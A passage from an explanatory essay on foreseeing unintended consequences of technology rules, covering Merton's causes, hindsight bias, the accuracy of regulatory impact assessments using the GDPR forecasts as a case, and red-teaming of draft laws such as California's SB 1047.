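# Anticipating unintended consequences of technology rules before they take effect

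## What is an unintended consequence of a rule, and when is it foreseeable?

In October 2014 the Spanish parliament passed a copyright law that required news aggregators, websites that collect headlines and extracts from other publications, to pay the publishers. Its supporters hoped to move money from Google to Spanish newspapers. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News that December, two weeks before the law took effect, and reopened it only in 2022. The newspapers got no fees from Google News and lost the readers it had sent them.

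An unintended consequence of a rule is an effect that its makers did not aim at, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Rules for technology have many such effects. Most European websites show consent banners, which ask permission to store or read data such as cookies on a visitor's device, and chip makers have responded to United States export limits by redesigning chips to fall just under those limits. People who try to find such effects ex ante (before a rule applies) draw on sociology, economics, law and the psychology of judgment. A legislator who learns of a bad effect before the vote can change the text, but one who learns of it ex post (after the rule has applied) must persuade a parliament to reopen a settled question.

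### Unforeseen, ignored or accepted

An unintended consequence of a rule is an effect that lawmakers did not set out to cause, whether or not they foresaw it. Andrews's *Better anticipating unintended consequences* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not intend the drowsiness but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive. Lawmakers make the same kind of trade-off when they foresee a drawback and accept it to get something they want more. This differs from cases in which they were warned of an effect but gave the warning no weight, and from cases in which nobody foresaw the effect.

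Better methods of analysis help to prevent effects that nobody foresaw, but they do little when warnings are ignored. The useful reform in that case is a duty to respond to warnings publicly. When lawmakers knowingly accepted a harmful effect, critics may dislike the tradeoff, but it was not a failure of foresight.

Documents usually show whether officials foresaw a rule's consequence, but if they don't mention the consequence, it is hard to tell. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that the officials behind China's one-child policy expected it to cause a shortage of girls and barred scholars from discussing the subject. Someone with only the published record would have concluded that the shortage surprised the officials.

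### Merton's five causes

In a 1936 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why purposeful action has "unanticipated consequences", and he named five causes. He later used "unintended" as a synonym for "unanticipated", which led to much of the confusion described above.

The first source of unintended consequences is ignorance, since people must act before they know everything that affects the result. In 1986 the United States Congress gave emails stored for more than 180 days weaker protection against government access than newer ones. Storage was expensive then, and a message left on a server for half a year looked abandoned. Within two decades people were keeping their whole correspondence online. The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering's *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) treats inaccurate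 technology forecasts as normal. It gives the example of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, whose planners expected people to use it mainly to run programs on distant university computers. Some readers of Merton, including Mica (2015) in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, list complexity as a separate source.

Merton used "error" to mean misreading a situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. Andrews cites a hospital computer system for entering doctors' orders. Planners introduced it to reduce medical mistakes, but patient mortality rose significantly afterward because the system did not perform in real use as they had expected.

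Merton called his third cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", a wish for the immediate result so strong that people disregard later ones. In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of encryption in exported software so that its agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Cryptographers objected that the permitted keys were too short to protect anyone. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites, including American ones, to fall back on the weak ciphers that remained in their software.

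Basic values work in a similar way, except that a moral conviction keeps people from considering further effects. The United States Senate voted 97 to 2 in 2018 to make websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking. Within days, the classifieds site Craigslist closed its personal ads section. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found that prosecutors had used the new offence once, and that evidence had become harder to gather because platforms had moved abroad.

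The last cause is a public prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Firms and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people then concluded that the programmers had exaggerated. Countries that had spent little also came through well, which supports that view, but it is hard to judge whether a warning was accurate once people have acted on it.

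### How people respond to a rule

Merton's causes mostly concern the person who acts. A rule's consequences depend just as much on how the people subject to it respond, and those responses fall into a few types.

The most common unintended consequence is that businesses comply in the cheapest way. Since 1986, California has required businesses to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals, and many put up the warning without testing anything because a sign costs less than laboratory tests or a lawsuit. Other businesses redesign a product so that it falls outside the rule or under a less strict part of it. Chrysler designed its PT Cruiser, which most people consider a small car, to meet the official definition of a light truck so that it would count toward a less strict fuel economy standard.

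Unlike redesign of this sort, evasion is illegal. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and switched the full pollution controls on only during them. Evasion is most likely where a rule conflicts with common habits. Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, points out that people obey rules in large part because of guilt and the disapproval of others, and that legal penalties alone have limited effect when users of a technology see nothing wrong in what they do.

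Firms can also withdraw from the market, as Google did in Spain, and foreign governments can retaliate. When France introduced a tax on the revenue of large digital companies in 2019, the United States threatened tariffs of up to 100% on French sparkling wine, cheese and other goods.

Much of this can be calculated. Someone with a draft rule can estimate how burdensome each of these responses would be for each group the rule would bind, and expect people to lean toward the least burdensome. This requires a fair knowledge of who is in the market and what they want, but no forecast of where the technology is going. The poor record of technology forecasting is therefore a weaker argument against trying to foresee a rule's effects than it may seem.

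### Where a check is possible

A rule goes through several stages before it takes effect. Officials first write a proposal, and they can carry out a regulatory impact assessment, a study that compares the expected costs and benefits of the rule with those of its alternatives. The proposal is easy to change at this stage because nobody has yet fought for the wording. Legislators then amend the text. An assessment of the original proposal does not cover what they add, so this is a good time for red-teaming, in which someone reads the draft as if they wanted to evade, exploit or abuse it.

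A rule's wording becomes harder to change once it is adopted, but legislators can leave room to revise or withdraw the rule by including a delayed start, a review date or an expiry date. After the vote, regulators issue guidance on what counts as compliance, and firms base their responses largely on that guidance. Before the rule applies generally, a government can also run a policy trial, which tests the rule on part of the population, or a regulatory sandbox, in which chosen firms test products under adapted rules and supervision. Some governments do this before they legislate. Once the rule applies to everyone, officials can observe its effects directly, but by then they can only correct the damage.

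### The Collingridge dilemma

Along this path, people learn more about a rule's effects but have less freedom to act on what they learn. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same problem for technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects show only as people build them into products, deploy them widely and arrange social and economic life around them.

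Gervais thinks regulation is more likely to fail when a technology is immature, so regulators should restrain themselves; a premature rule may cut off a line of development that would have brought large benefits. Andrews, by contrast, describes the drawbacks of waiting. Courts usually require evidence of harm, and legislatures tend to act only after a problem has attracted headlines and organised advocates. Andrews grants that late action rests on evidence and wastes less effort on trivial worries. Gervais's argument is sound, but it addresses only half of the dilemma, because a government that waits until the effects are clear will find that change has become expensive.

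Collingridge's answer was to choose courses of action that are easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, his recommendations included keeping several technical options open, making performance less sensitive to error and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to replace. Applied to rules, this approach favours review dates and small first steps. Genus and Stirling also take from him the point that similar decisions may provide the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake, even when people know little yet about the technology itself.

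### A test of foreseeability

An effect is foreseeable if someone could have worked it out before the decision, using information available then and a method that was practical at the time. Four questions test whether an effect meets this definition.

1. Was the information available before the decision?
2. Did anyone state the effect specifically, saying who would do what? "This will hurt the internet" does not count. "Google News will close in Spain" does.
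3. Would an affordable method have found it?
4. How many false alarms, warnings that did not come true, did the same method produce?

An effect was foreseeable if the information needed to predict it was available and could have been obtained with reasonable effort before the rule took effect. A specific warning is strong evidence that the effect was foreseeable, but the absence of one proves little, since perhaps nobody looked. Counting a critic's false alarms helps distinguish foresight from luck. A critic who predicts disaster for every bill will sometimes be right, but lawmakers would still have been unwise to follow that critic's advice each time.

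The Spanish case does well on the first and third questions. In 2011, after Belgian newspapers had won a copyright case against Google, the company dropped them from its search results until they gave permission to return. An official could have learned this in an afternoon. Andrews calls reasoning from an earlier case analogising, and notes that an analogy rests on relevant similarities and is weakened by differences. Here, though, one difference made the warning stronger, because Spanish publishers could not waive their fee and so could not accept the compromise that had ended the Belgian dispute.

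### Hindsight bias

The Belgian precedent looks decisive to anyone who knows how the Spanish story ended. In 2014 an official could as reasonably have cited France, where Google had set up a 60 million euro fund for publishers in 2013 under the threat of a similar law. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how likely it was beforehand, without noticing how much the outcome has changed one's view. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard experiments in 1975. In *Judgment and Decision Making* he traces his interest to a history of Pearl Harbor, which showed how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been obscured by noise.

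Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how hindsight affects judgments of fault. They asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay for a winter bridge operator, who could raise a drawbridge if the river threatened to flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1,000,000. The usual legal formula requires a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of harm times the loss, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. At a mock planning hearing before any flood, 24% of one group chose to hire the operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a mock trial after a flood and were told to judge by what the city had known, and 57% of them held that the city should have hired the operator. Telling some of the mock jurors about hindsight and asking them to imagine other outcomes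 made no measurable difference.

The sample was small and the jurors did not deliberate, but the bias itself has wide support. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 in standardised units. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a success with 890 participants and two failures. The components of the bias also do not always occur together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable once they knew the result, yet their memory of their own predictions still shifted toward it. These findings give anyone who studies old rules reason to distrust interviews in which officials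 or critics recall what they expected.

The outcome of a rule is evidence of how probable that outcome was, so it shouldn't be ignored altogether. *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for failing to consider this evidence systematically. Suppose two accounts of a rule seem equally plausible, one giving a bad effect a 50% chance and the other 5%. If the effect then occurs, the first account becomes ten times as likely as the second. Hindsight bias is shifting further towards the first account than the evidence supports.

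*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own warning about it failed because their participants, unlike those in the studies where the technique worked, didn't have to write the alternatives down. Someone studying a past rule can do the equivalent by reading documents dated before the decision and collecting the warnings that proved wrong along with the one that came true.

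## How does a regulatory impact assessment forecast effects, and how accurate is it?

The regulatory impact assessment is usually the most detailed dated record of what officials expected from a rule, so it is a good place to find predictions unaffected by hindsight. Governments rely on it more than on any other formal method. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on handling personal data, shows how the method works and where it goes wrong. Before the GDPR was adopted, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, forecast that it would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, while the UK government, then an EU member, forecast a net burden.

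### Problem, baseline and options

An assessment starts by describing the problem and explaining why existing law will not solve it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) for the GDPR described a market split among 27 national data protection laws, and individuals who had lost control of their data.

The next step is to set the baseline, the expected course of events without the rule. Officials measure every effect against it, so a mistake here affects all the later figures. The baseline can differ from the present. If firms are about to give up a practice anyway, banning it adds little cost or benefit. The choice of baseline can also make a large law's effects look small. The culture ministry (DCMS) put the total net benefit at £6.08 million in *Data Protection Bill 2017/18* (2017), its assessment of the British law that accompanied the GDPR. The GDPR was going to apply anyway,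 so most of the burden belonged to the baseline, which probably explains the small figure.

Officials then compare options. For the GDPR, they considered a mild option (guidance and voluntary schemes), a middle option (a new regulation), and a strict option (much more detailed rules enforced by a central EU agency). They found the mild option too limited and parts of the strict one too expensive, so they chose the middle one with a few additions. Many assessments follow this pattern, which raises the question of whether officials seriously considered the mild and strict options.

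### Putting a number on the costs

For paperwork and similar duties, the Commission uses a formula known as the standard cost model:

yearly cost = hours per task × hourly wage × number of firms × times per year

Before the GDPR, firms had to notify national authorities of their data processing. Officials assumed that each notification took four hours of clerical work at €50 an hour. The four-hour figure had some support, since the Dutch authority had said that a notification took about half a day. Authorities had reported 552,840 new notifications in 2009, which the officials rounded up to 650,000 because five countries had sent no figures. The officials therefore estimated that notifications cost €130 million a year (4 × €50 × 650,000) and that abolishing the duty would save that amount.

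The formula suits a form that many firms fill in the same way, but it leaves out products that firms decide not to launch and time that customers lose. Benefits are even harder to estimate, and the Commission described the gain in privacy without giving it a monetary value.

Costs and benefits also arrive in different years. Analysts discount later amounts and add up the results to get the net present value:

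net present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. A benefit of €100 million ten years away counts as €74 million today at a rate of 3%, and as €51 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters most for rules with immediate costs and distant benefits.

A sensitivity test repeats the calculation with other plausible inputs. The UK Government's *Data Use and Access Act enactment impact assessment* estimates a net benefit of £10.6 billion over ten years, with a low case of £3.2 billion and a high case of £20.1 billion. The range shows that officials were fairly confident the Act would bring a net benefit but very unsure how large it would be.

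The Commission was less open about the cost of data protection officers, who supervise a firm's handling of personal data. Officials estimated that an officer cost €80,000 a year and that the EU had 40,000 large firms. The total would be €3.2 billion if every large firm had to hire one, but €320 million if nine in ten already had somebody doing the job. The officials had general reasons to think that many firms did, but no count, and the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) gave only the lower figure. A simple calculation would have shown that the cost would cancel the €2.3 billion saving if about 29,000 large firms, or 72% of them, had to hire an officer.

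### Who checks an assessment

In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of these rules, and to analyse alternatives when a rule's yearly effect on the economy reaches $100 million. President Biden doubled that threshold in 2023, and Trump returned it to $100 million in January 2025. A month later, Trump extended the review to independent agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which make many of the rules for technology companies. Under the guidance in force since then, which dates from 2003, agencies should discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%.

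A proposal normally needs a positive opinion on its assessment from the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, some of whose members come from outside the EU institutions. After two negative opinions, it needs special political clearance to go forward. The Commission can also skip the assessment. In November 2025 it proposed changes to the GDPR, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, with a shorter staff paper instead of a full assessment.

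Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, a group of independent experts, judges whether the evidence and analysis in an assessment are "fit for purpose" and leaves the merits of the policy to ministers. It gave that rating to the £6.08 million assessment of 2017. Under the government's September 2023 framework, departments must consult the committee earlier, while still choosing between options, if a measure would change business costs by more than £10 million a year.

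Reviewers of this kind can tell whether an assessment's reasoning is coherent, but far fewer people have studied whether its forecasts come true.

### How forecasts compare with outcomes

The best-known study comparing forecasts with later evidence is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), by economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. It compares official forecasts for 28 rules, mostly environmental and workplace ones, with later studies of the same rules. The forecasts overestimated total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for 3.

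For federal environmental and workplace rules, officials often got unit costs, such as the cost per plant or per tonne of pollution removed, about right, and they overestimated them about as often as they underestimated them. The totals were wrong mainly because the quantities were wrong. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) give a hypothetical example in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, the working paper behind the article. Officials expect 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in all. If 150 plants need the equipment, the total is $30 million, although the cost per plant was right. If 200 plants spend $100,000 each, the total matches the forecast, although both inputs were wrong by a factor of two.

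Forecast quantities differed from actual ones for two main reasons. The first was that some baselines were wrong. Officials greatly overestimated how many workers a rule on cotton dust would affect, and forecasts for the 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide did not account for about two million tons of reductions that came from railway deregulation and other causes unrelated to the limits. The second was that some firms did not comply. Spending under a 1976 standard for coke ovens fell far short of the forecast mainly because many plants ignored the standard. Noncompliance of this kind makes a rule cost less than forecast, but it also reduces the rule's benefits.

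Innovation explains part of the rest. In the 1970s officials expected a limit on a chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted and only three cows died. Forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives such as tradable permits, perhaps because such rules reward firms for finding cheaper methods.

In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules to find out why forecasts fail. For 10 of the rules, firms complied differently than the agency had expected. The baseline was inadequate for eight rules, and the agency had given too little weight to innovation for six. Fraas and colleagues could not say whether costs were generally above or below the forecasts. They could compare total cost with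 the forecast for only three rules, and found that two forecasts were too high and one was about right.

In several cases, the agency had not asked what response would be cheapest for firms, so the figure of 10 out of 13 is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that an official can predict firms' responses by asking that question. Its analysts typically priced the installation and upkeep of one or more known control technologies and assumed that nothing else about the firm would change. They expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to the new standard within ten years, but the railways rebuilt 6% and seem to have put off the work and accepted higher running costs. Under another rule, some paper mills cut their costs by making less bleached paper. An analyst who had compared the options from the firm's side might well have predicted both responses.

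Forecasts that take innovation into account can also be wrong. For a 2010 rule on renewable fuels, the EPA counted on large volumes of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but the industry never produced it at the expected scale.

### Do officials exaggerate costs?

Simpson (2011), an economist at the EPA, argued in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that the usual evidence does not prove that regulators overstate costs. That evidence comes from surveys that average the ratio of forecast to actual cost and find a result above one. Some commentators conclude from this record that regulators do overstate costs and should lower their estimates.

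Suppose a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal probability. The correct forecast is the mean, 100. If the cost turns out to be 50, the ratio of forecast to outcome is 2, and if it turns out to be 150, the ratio is two thirds. The two ratios average 1⅓, even though the forecast was unbiased, because the low outcome raises the ratio by more than the high outcome lowers it.

Counting how often forecasts are too high is also a weak test, because the distribution of costs is skewed. Total cost is the cost per firm multiplied by the number of firms, and both are uncertain. If each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their product has a mean of 0.25, but about 60% of outcomes fall below that. An official who always forecast the mean correctly would therefore still overestimate about 60% of the time. This much skew would not explain a record of 14 overestimates and 3 underestimates,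 though a more skewed distribution could.

Simpson then ran a better test on 18 rules from four countries, fitting a line that predicted the later estimates from the forecasts. If the forecasts were unbiased, the line should have a slope of one and an intercept of zero. The slope was 0.948 and the intercept −0.092, and chance could explain both differences. The sample is small, and in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns against reading the result as strong evidence that forecasts are unbiased. The spread is more informative. The ratio of forecast to later estimate ranged from 0.2 to 11.2, so a government that corrected every forecast downward would make some very bad ones worse.

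### From power plants to software

Nearly all of this evidence concerns physical pollution and workplace hazards. Half the studies Fraas and colleagues reviewed deal with two programmes for power plants, because federal agencies publish detailed data on boilers, fuel and emissions. Nothing similar exists for most digital services, where the companies hold the data.

Quantity errors are probably at least as common for technology rules. An environmental agency can usually list the plants it regulates, but a law on personal data may cover even a bakery with a mailing list. Unexpected forms of compliance are probably common too, because changing a website is much easier than rebuilding a locomotive.

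The direction of the errors is less likely to carry over to technology rules. Harrington and colleagues list costs that official studies usually omit, including discouraged investment, slower innovation and shifts from one product to another. They argue that these costs are probably negligible for most single-industry rules. That argument is weak for a privacy law, which affects almost every industry, or for a rule on general-purpose software. Officials may overestimate the direct cost of such a rule but leave out most of its total cost.

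### The Commission's GDPR forecast

The Commission's €2.3 billion figure covered only duties to provide information ("purely in terms of administrative burden", according to the summary). It did not include data protection officers or the formal privacy studies that the law requires for risky projects.

Most of the saving came from replacing 27 national laws with one. Officials assumed that a firm established in another EU country spent €5,000 every five years adapting to that country's law: €2,500 for lawyers, €2,000 for translation and €500 for clerical work. That is €1,000 a year for each additional country.

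The number of firms was much harder to estimate. Officials began with 21 million enterprises and estimated, from a voluntary survey with 383 responses, that 42% of them handled personal data in the legal sense. They took the share of firms that sold to other EU countries, 21%, from surveys about cross-border trade, and assumed that half of those firms had an establishment abroad. This left 926,000 firms, most of them active in at least four other countries, and a total saving of €2.9 billion. If officials had assumed a quarter instead of half, the saving would have been almost €1.5 billion smaller.

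| Change | Calculation | Effect on business |
|---|---|---|
| One law replaces 27 | €1,000 a year per firm and extra country | saves €2,911m a year |
| End of notifications | 4 hours × €50 × 650,000 | saves €130m a year |
| Proof of compliance | 4 hours × €50 × 8.8m firms, every three years | costs about €580m a year |
| Clearer information for individuals | 2 hours × €50 × 8.8m firms, once | costs €882m once, or €176m a year over five years |
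| Breach notices outside telecoms | 1,000 × €20,000 | costs €20m a year |

The document puts the annual saving at €2.3 billion in the main text and €1.56 billion in the annex with the calculations. The gap matches the difference between spreading the one-off cost of clearer information over five years, which gives the higher total, and counting it all in one year.

In September 2011 the Commission's Impact Assessment Board, the predecessor of today's scrutiny board, reviewed a draft. The board wrote in *Impact Assessment on Reform of Personal Data Protection in the EU* (2011) that the basis for the estimates needed to be "clear and robust". It also asked for more evidence that differences between national laws caused real problems, and for a closer look at small firms and competitiveness. Officials answered that they had entirely revised the calculations, but the published version still had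 its two totals. Its table on small firms also multiplied by 0.001, or one firm in a thousand, while the text below the table called this 0.001%.

### The British forecast

Britain's Ministry of Justice published its own assessment of the draft European data protection regulation in November 2012. It estimated a net cost of £100 million to £360 million a year for the UK alone, according to *UK Government Challenges Expected Benefits of Draft European Data Protection Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Information Age's *New EU data rules will cost UK £220m a year, says MoJ* reports an estimated benefit of £150 million and cost of £370 million for 2016–17, when the ministry expected the law to start.

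The two forecasts can hardly both have been right about the UK. The UK made up roughly a seventh of the EU economy, so its proportional share of the Commission's figure would be a saving of more than €300 million. The forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, though, since one country can lose while the EU as a whole gains.

Much of the disagreement came from what each side counted. The ministry included duties that the Commission had left out of its headline figure. Hunton's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* lists about £80 million a year for privacy studies, plus the cost of employing data protection officers. The ministry objected that the Commission had ignored the extra requests people would make to see their data once those requests became free. According to The Register's *Gah! EU data protection will STIFLE business, moans gov.UK*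 (2012), the ministry also thought the Commission may have overstated the benefits of a single law.

The estimates differed most on security breaches. The Commission expected 1,000 additional breach notices a year across the EU. The ministry cited a survey in which 45% of large British companies and 11% of small ones had at least one breach a year, and estimated that reporting them would cost £30 million to £130 million in the UK alone.

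National authorities received about 89,000 breach notices in the GDPR's first year, so the Commission's estimate was far too low. The British figure of 11% of small firms with employees looks too high. There were more than a million such firms, so it would have meant over 100,000 notices, but the UK regulator received about 14,000. The Commission may also have overestimated the cost of each notice. Only 12 firms in its survey could say what informing people about a breach had cost them, and none gave a figure above €5,000, a quarter of what officials assumed for a notice.

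The large saving expected from a single law also shrank, because the final text let countries set many rules themselves, such as the age at which a child can consent to online services. In 2020 the Commission acknowledged that national rules still differed. Nobody seems to have measured the net administrative cost afterwards, but on these two items the evidence supports the British doubts more than the Commission's headline estimate.

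### What researchers measured afterwards

Both forecasts barely covered the effects that economists have studied most since 2018, such as the disappearance of apps. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) disputes this. If the law had made so many apps unviable, Apple's store should have shrunk in a similar way. The number of apps there stayed constant as the GDPR took effect, though it had fallen by 8% beforehand and fell by another 10% over the following quarters. The comparison is rough because Apple and Google run their stores differently. Google also removes apps for its own reasons, and outsiders cannot easily tell which ones. Ordinary turnover is high as well. *Before and after GDPR*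 (2021) found that only 34% of the apps collected from Google's store in 2017 were still there in early 2020. The law may well have removed some apps, but the estimate of a third is too uncertain to rely on.

The same researchers also measured the tracking of users by outside companies, which the law was meant to change. The median app contained links to 9 tracking addresses in 2017 and 11 in 2020. Without a comparison group, this rise does not show that the GDPR had no effect, since tracking might otherwise have grown faster. But the data show no sign of the large improvement in control over personal data that the Commission had counted as a benefit.

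The Commission had expected the reform to lower barriers for new firms. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. Smaller suppliers lost the most, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

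Costs inside firms are the hardest to observe. Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the European privacy law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than they otherwise would have, which the researchers judged equivalent to a 20% rise in the cost of data. A privacy law is meant to cause some of that reduction. An assessment that counts only paperwork hours would miss both the cost and the benefit.

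The 2012 document's remark about consent has proved more accurate than the totals. Officials rejected making consent the main legal ground for using data, partly because it might lead to numerous "artificial" expressions of consent. They did not apply that concern to their preferred option, and expected its clearer consent rules to add no significant cost.

### The text that nobody assessed

Both forecasts were based on a draft. The Commission published its proposal in January 2012, members of the European Parliament proposed almost 4,000 amendments, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted the final text in April 2016. By then the rules behind several of the estimates had changed. The draft required a data protection officer in every firm with 250 or more employees, but under the final law the requirement depends on what a firm does with data, regardless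 of its size. The draft required firms to report all breaches, within 24 hours where feasible, while the final law exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk and allows 72 hours. The maximum fine rose from 2% to 4% of worldwide turnover.

The EU's Parliament and Council have no firm duty to assess their own amendments. In a 2016 agreement on law-making, they undertook to assess substantial ones when they consider it appropriate and necessary. Parliament has seldom asked its research service to do this, and the Council has assessed its amendments even less often. The Commission's assessment of the AI Act, for example, did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, which Parliament and the Council added later.

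Other systems have different gaps. The British government updates an assessment when a bill becomes law, as it did for the Data Use and Access Act, but by then Parliament has voted. In the United States, the duty to prepare assessments falls on agencies. Congress receives estimates of a bill's cost to the budget and of the direct costs it would impose on states and businesses, but no general comparison of its costs and benefits with those of the alternatives.

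Some of the missing work would cost little. The Commission's GDPR calculation has few inputs, so an official with the spreadsheet could have rerun it for the new rules on breaches within a day. Time is a greater obstacle than money, because EU negotiators often settle the most disputed wording in a final overnight session.

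## How is a law red-teamed?

An impact assessment takes months, and legislators may rewrite the rule before officials have finished. Red-teaming can keep pace with a changing bill because it needs little more than the current wording and a few people who know the affected trade. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy.

In December 2017, thirteen American tax scholars and practitioners red-teamed a tax bill that Congress was about to pass. *The Games They Will Play* (Glogower, Kamin et al., 2017) described drafting errors and legal ways for well-advised taxpayers to pay less than Congress intended. For example, the bill capped the deduction for state and local taxes, and the paper warned that states could restructure their taxes so that residents kept the benefit. Within months, New York, New Jersey and Connecticut had passed laws that let residents make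 deductible gifts to public funds in return for credits against their state or local taxes. In 2019, the Treasury completed regulations that blocked this workaround.

### The procedure

Practitioners differ in the details, but a full exercise has seven steps.

1. Fix the text. Everyone works from one dated version, definitions included, because a flaw in last month's draft may have gone.
2. List the actors. Besides the firm that the rule binds, these are its rivals, people who mean to evade the rule, auditors, an ambitious enforcer, an official hostile to the technology and, for many technology rules, a foreign state.
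3. Give each actor a realistic goal. An auditor wants to satisfy the letter of the law and keep the client.
4. Find the cheapest route through the wording to that goal.
5. Tie every finding to a clause. "Officials will abuse this" gives a drafter nothing to change.
6. Redraft the clause, and check that it still does its job.
7. Test the new text, since a repair can open another route.

One quick test is to apply the draft to the event that prompted it. In 2026 members of Congress proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order AI developers to restrict or shut down a system in an emergency, partly in response to a security incident at OpenAI. The published draft generally excluded incidents during structured testing. As TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out, OpenAI had said the incident happened during an internal evaluation,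 so the bill might not have covered it.

### Games with live players

The tax scholars did a desk exercise, in which readers work through a text and imagine each actor's moves. In a tabletop game, people play the actors and respond to one another. A game costs more to organise and covers fewer clauses, but the players may do things that a lone reader would not think of.

The British government used a game to help write rules for crewless ships. Policy Lab, a government team that tries out new ways of making policy, built it in 2019 with the regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency. The game modelled dealings between harbour masters and the operators of autonomous ships. In each scenario, the harbour master had to weigh the risks and decide whether to let a ship operate. According to Policy Lab's *Introducing RegBox* (2024), the results contributed to a major revision of a code of practice.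 The revised code contained the first legal requirements for remotely steered crewless vessels in British waters. The agency later adapted the game for its own use. However, Policy Lab is promoting the method and does not say which requirements came from the game, so it is hard to judge what an ordinary consultation would have missed.

Most published games on technology policy test strategies rather than the wording of rules. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* reports an exercise on chips with players from Congress, the executive branch and industry. The players generally found no good short-term response to the shortage that would follow if China attempted to unify with Taiwan. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI in which players divide up research effort and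 choose two open-ended policy actions per turn. The two-action limit makes attention scarce, as it is in government. But players in such a game can "regulate" without writing a definition or an exemption, so there is no text to check for loopholes.

### A prosecutor and a $400 million outage

The best-documented red-teaming of an AI bill is Neil Chilson's *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024), a desk exercise on California's SB 1047 conducted shortly before the final votes. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, and required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had held a senior post at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had opposed the bill from the start.

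His first scenario is set in 2030. A security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting, including those of airlines and a power company. A subcontractor's code-checking tool, which relied on a large AI model, had missed the error. The damage comes to $400 million, and one person suffers severe kidney damage because a home dialysis machine fails. An ambitious prosecutor targets the model's developer, which has the most money and the best-known name.

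Chilson's prosecutor first has to show a critical harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set a threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage for two kinds of event: a model carrying out, or giving precise instructions for, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a lightly supervised model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The bill also covered "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity", under which the prosecutor argues that $400 million in damage is comparable to $500 million.

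A court would probably reject this argument, though it is credible enough for a prosecutor to open a case with. The catch-all wording has no minimum, and the bill required courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. But courts usually read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering things of the same kind as the items before it. A botched update is not an attack, and the model did nothing resembling a crime. The $500 million figure would also have little point if $400 million were enough.

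The next question is causation. The bill excluded harms from a model combined with other software unless the model "materially contribute[d]" to the software's ability to cause them. Chilson thinks the exclusion would not help the developer, because the model contributed to the failure of the whole system. That is doubtful. The model, like the security company's own reviewers, overlooked the error that allowed the update to do damage, but failing to catch an error is a weak form of contribution.

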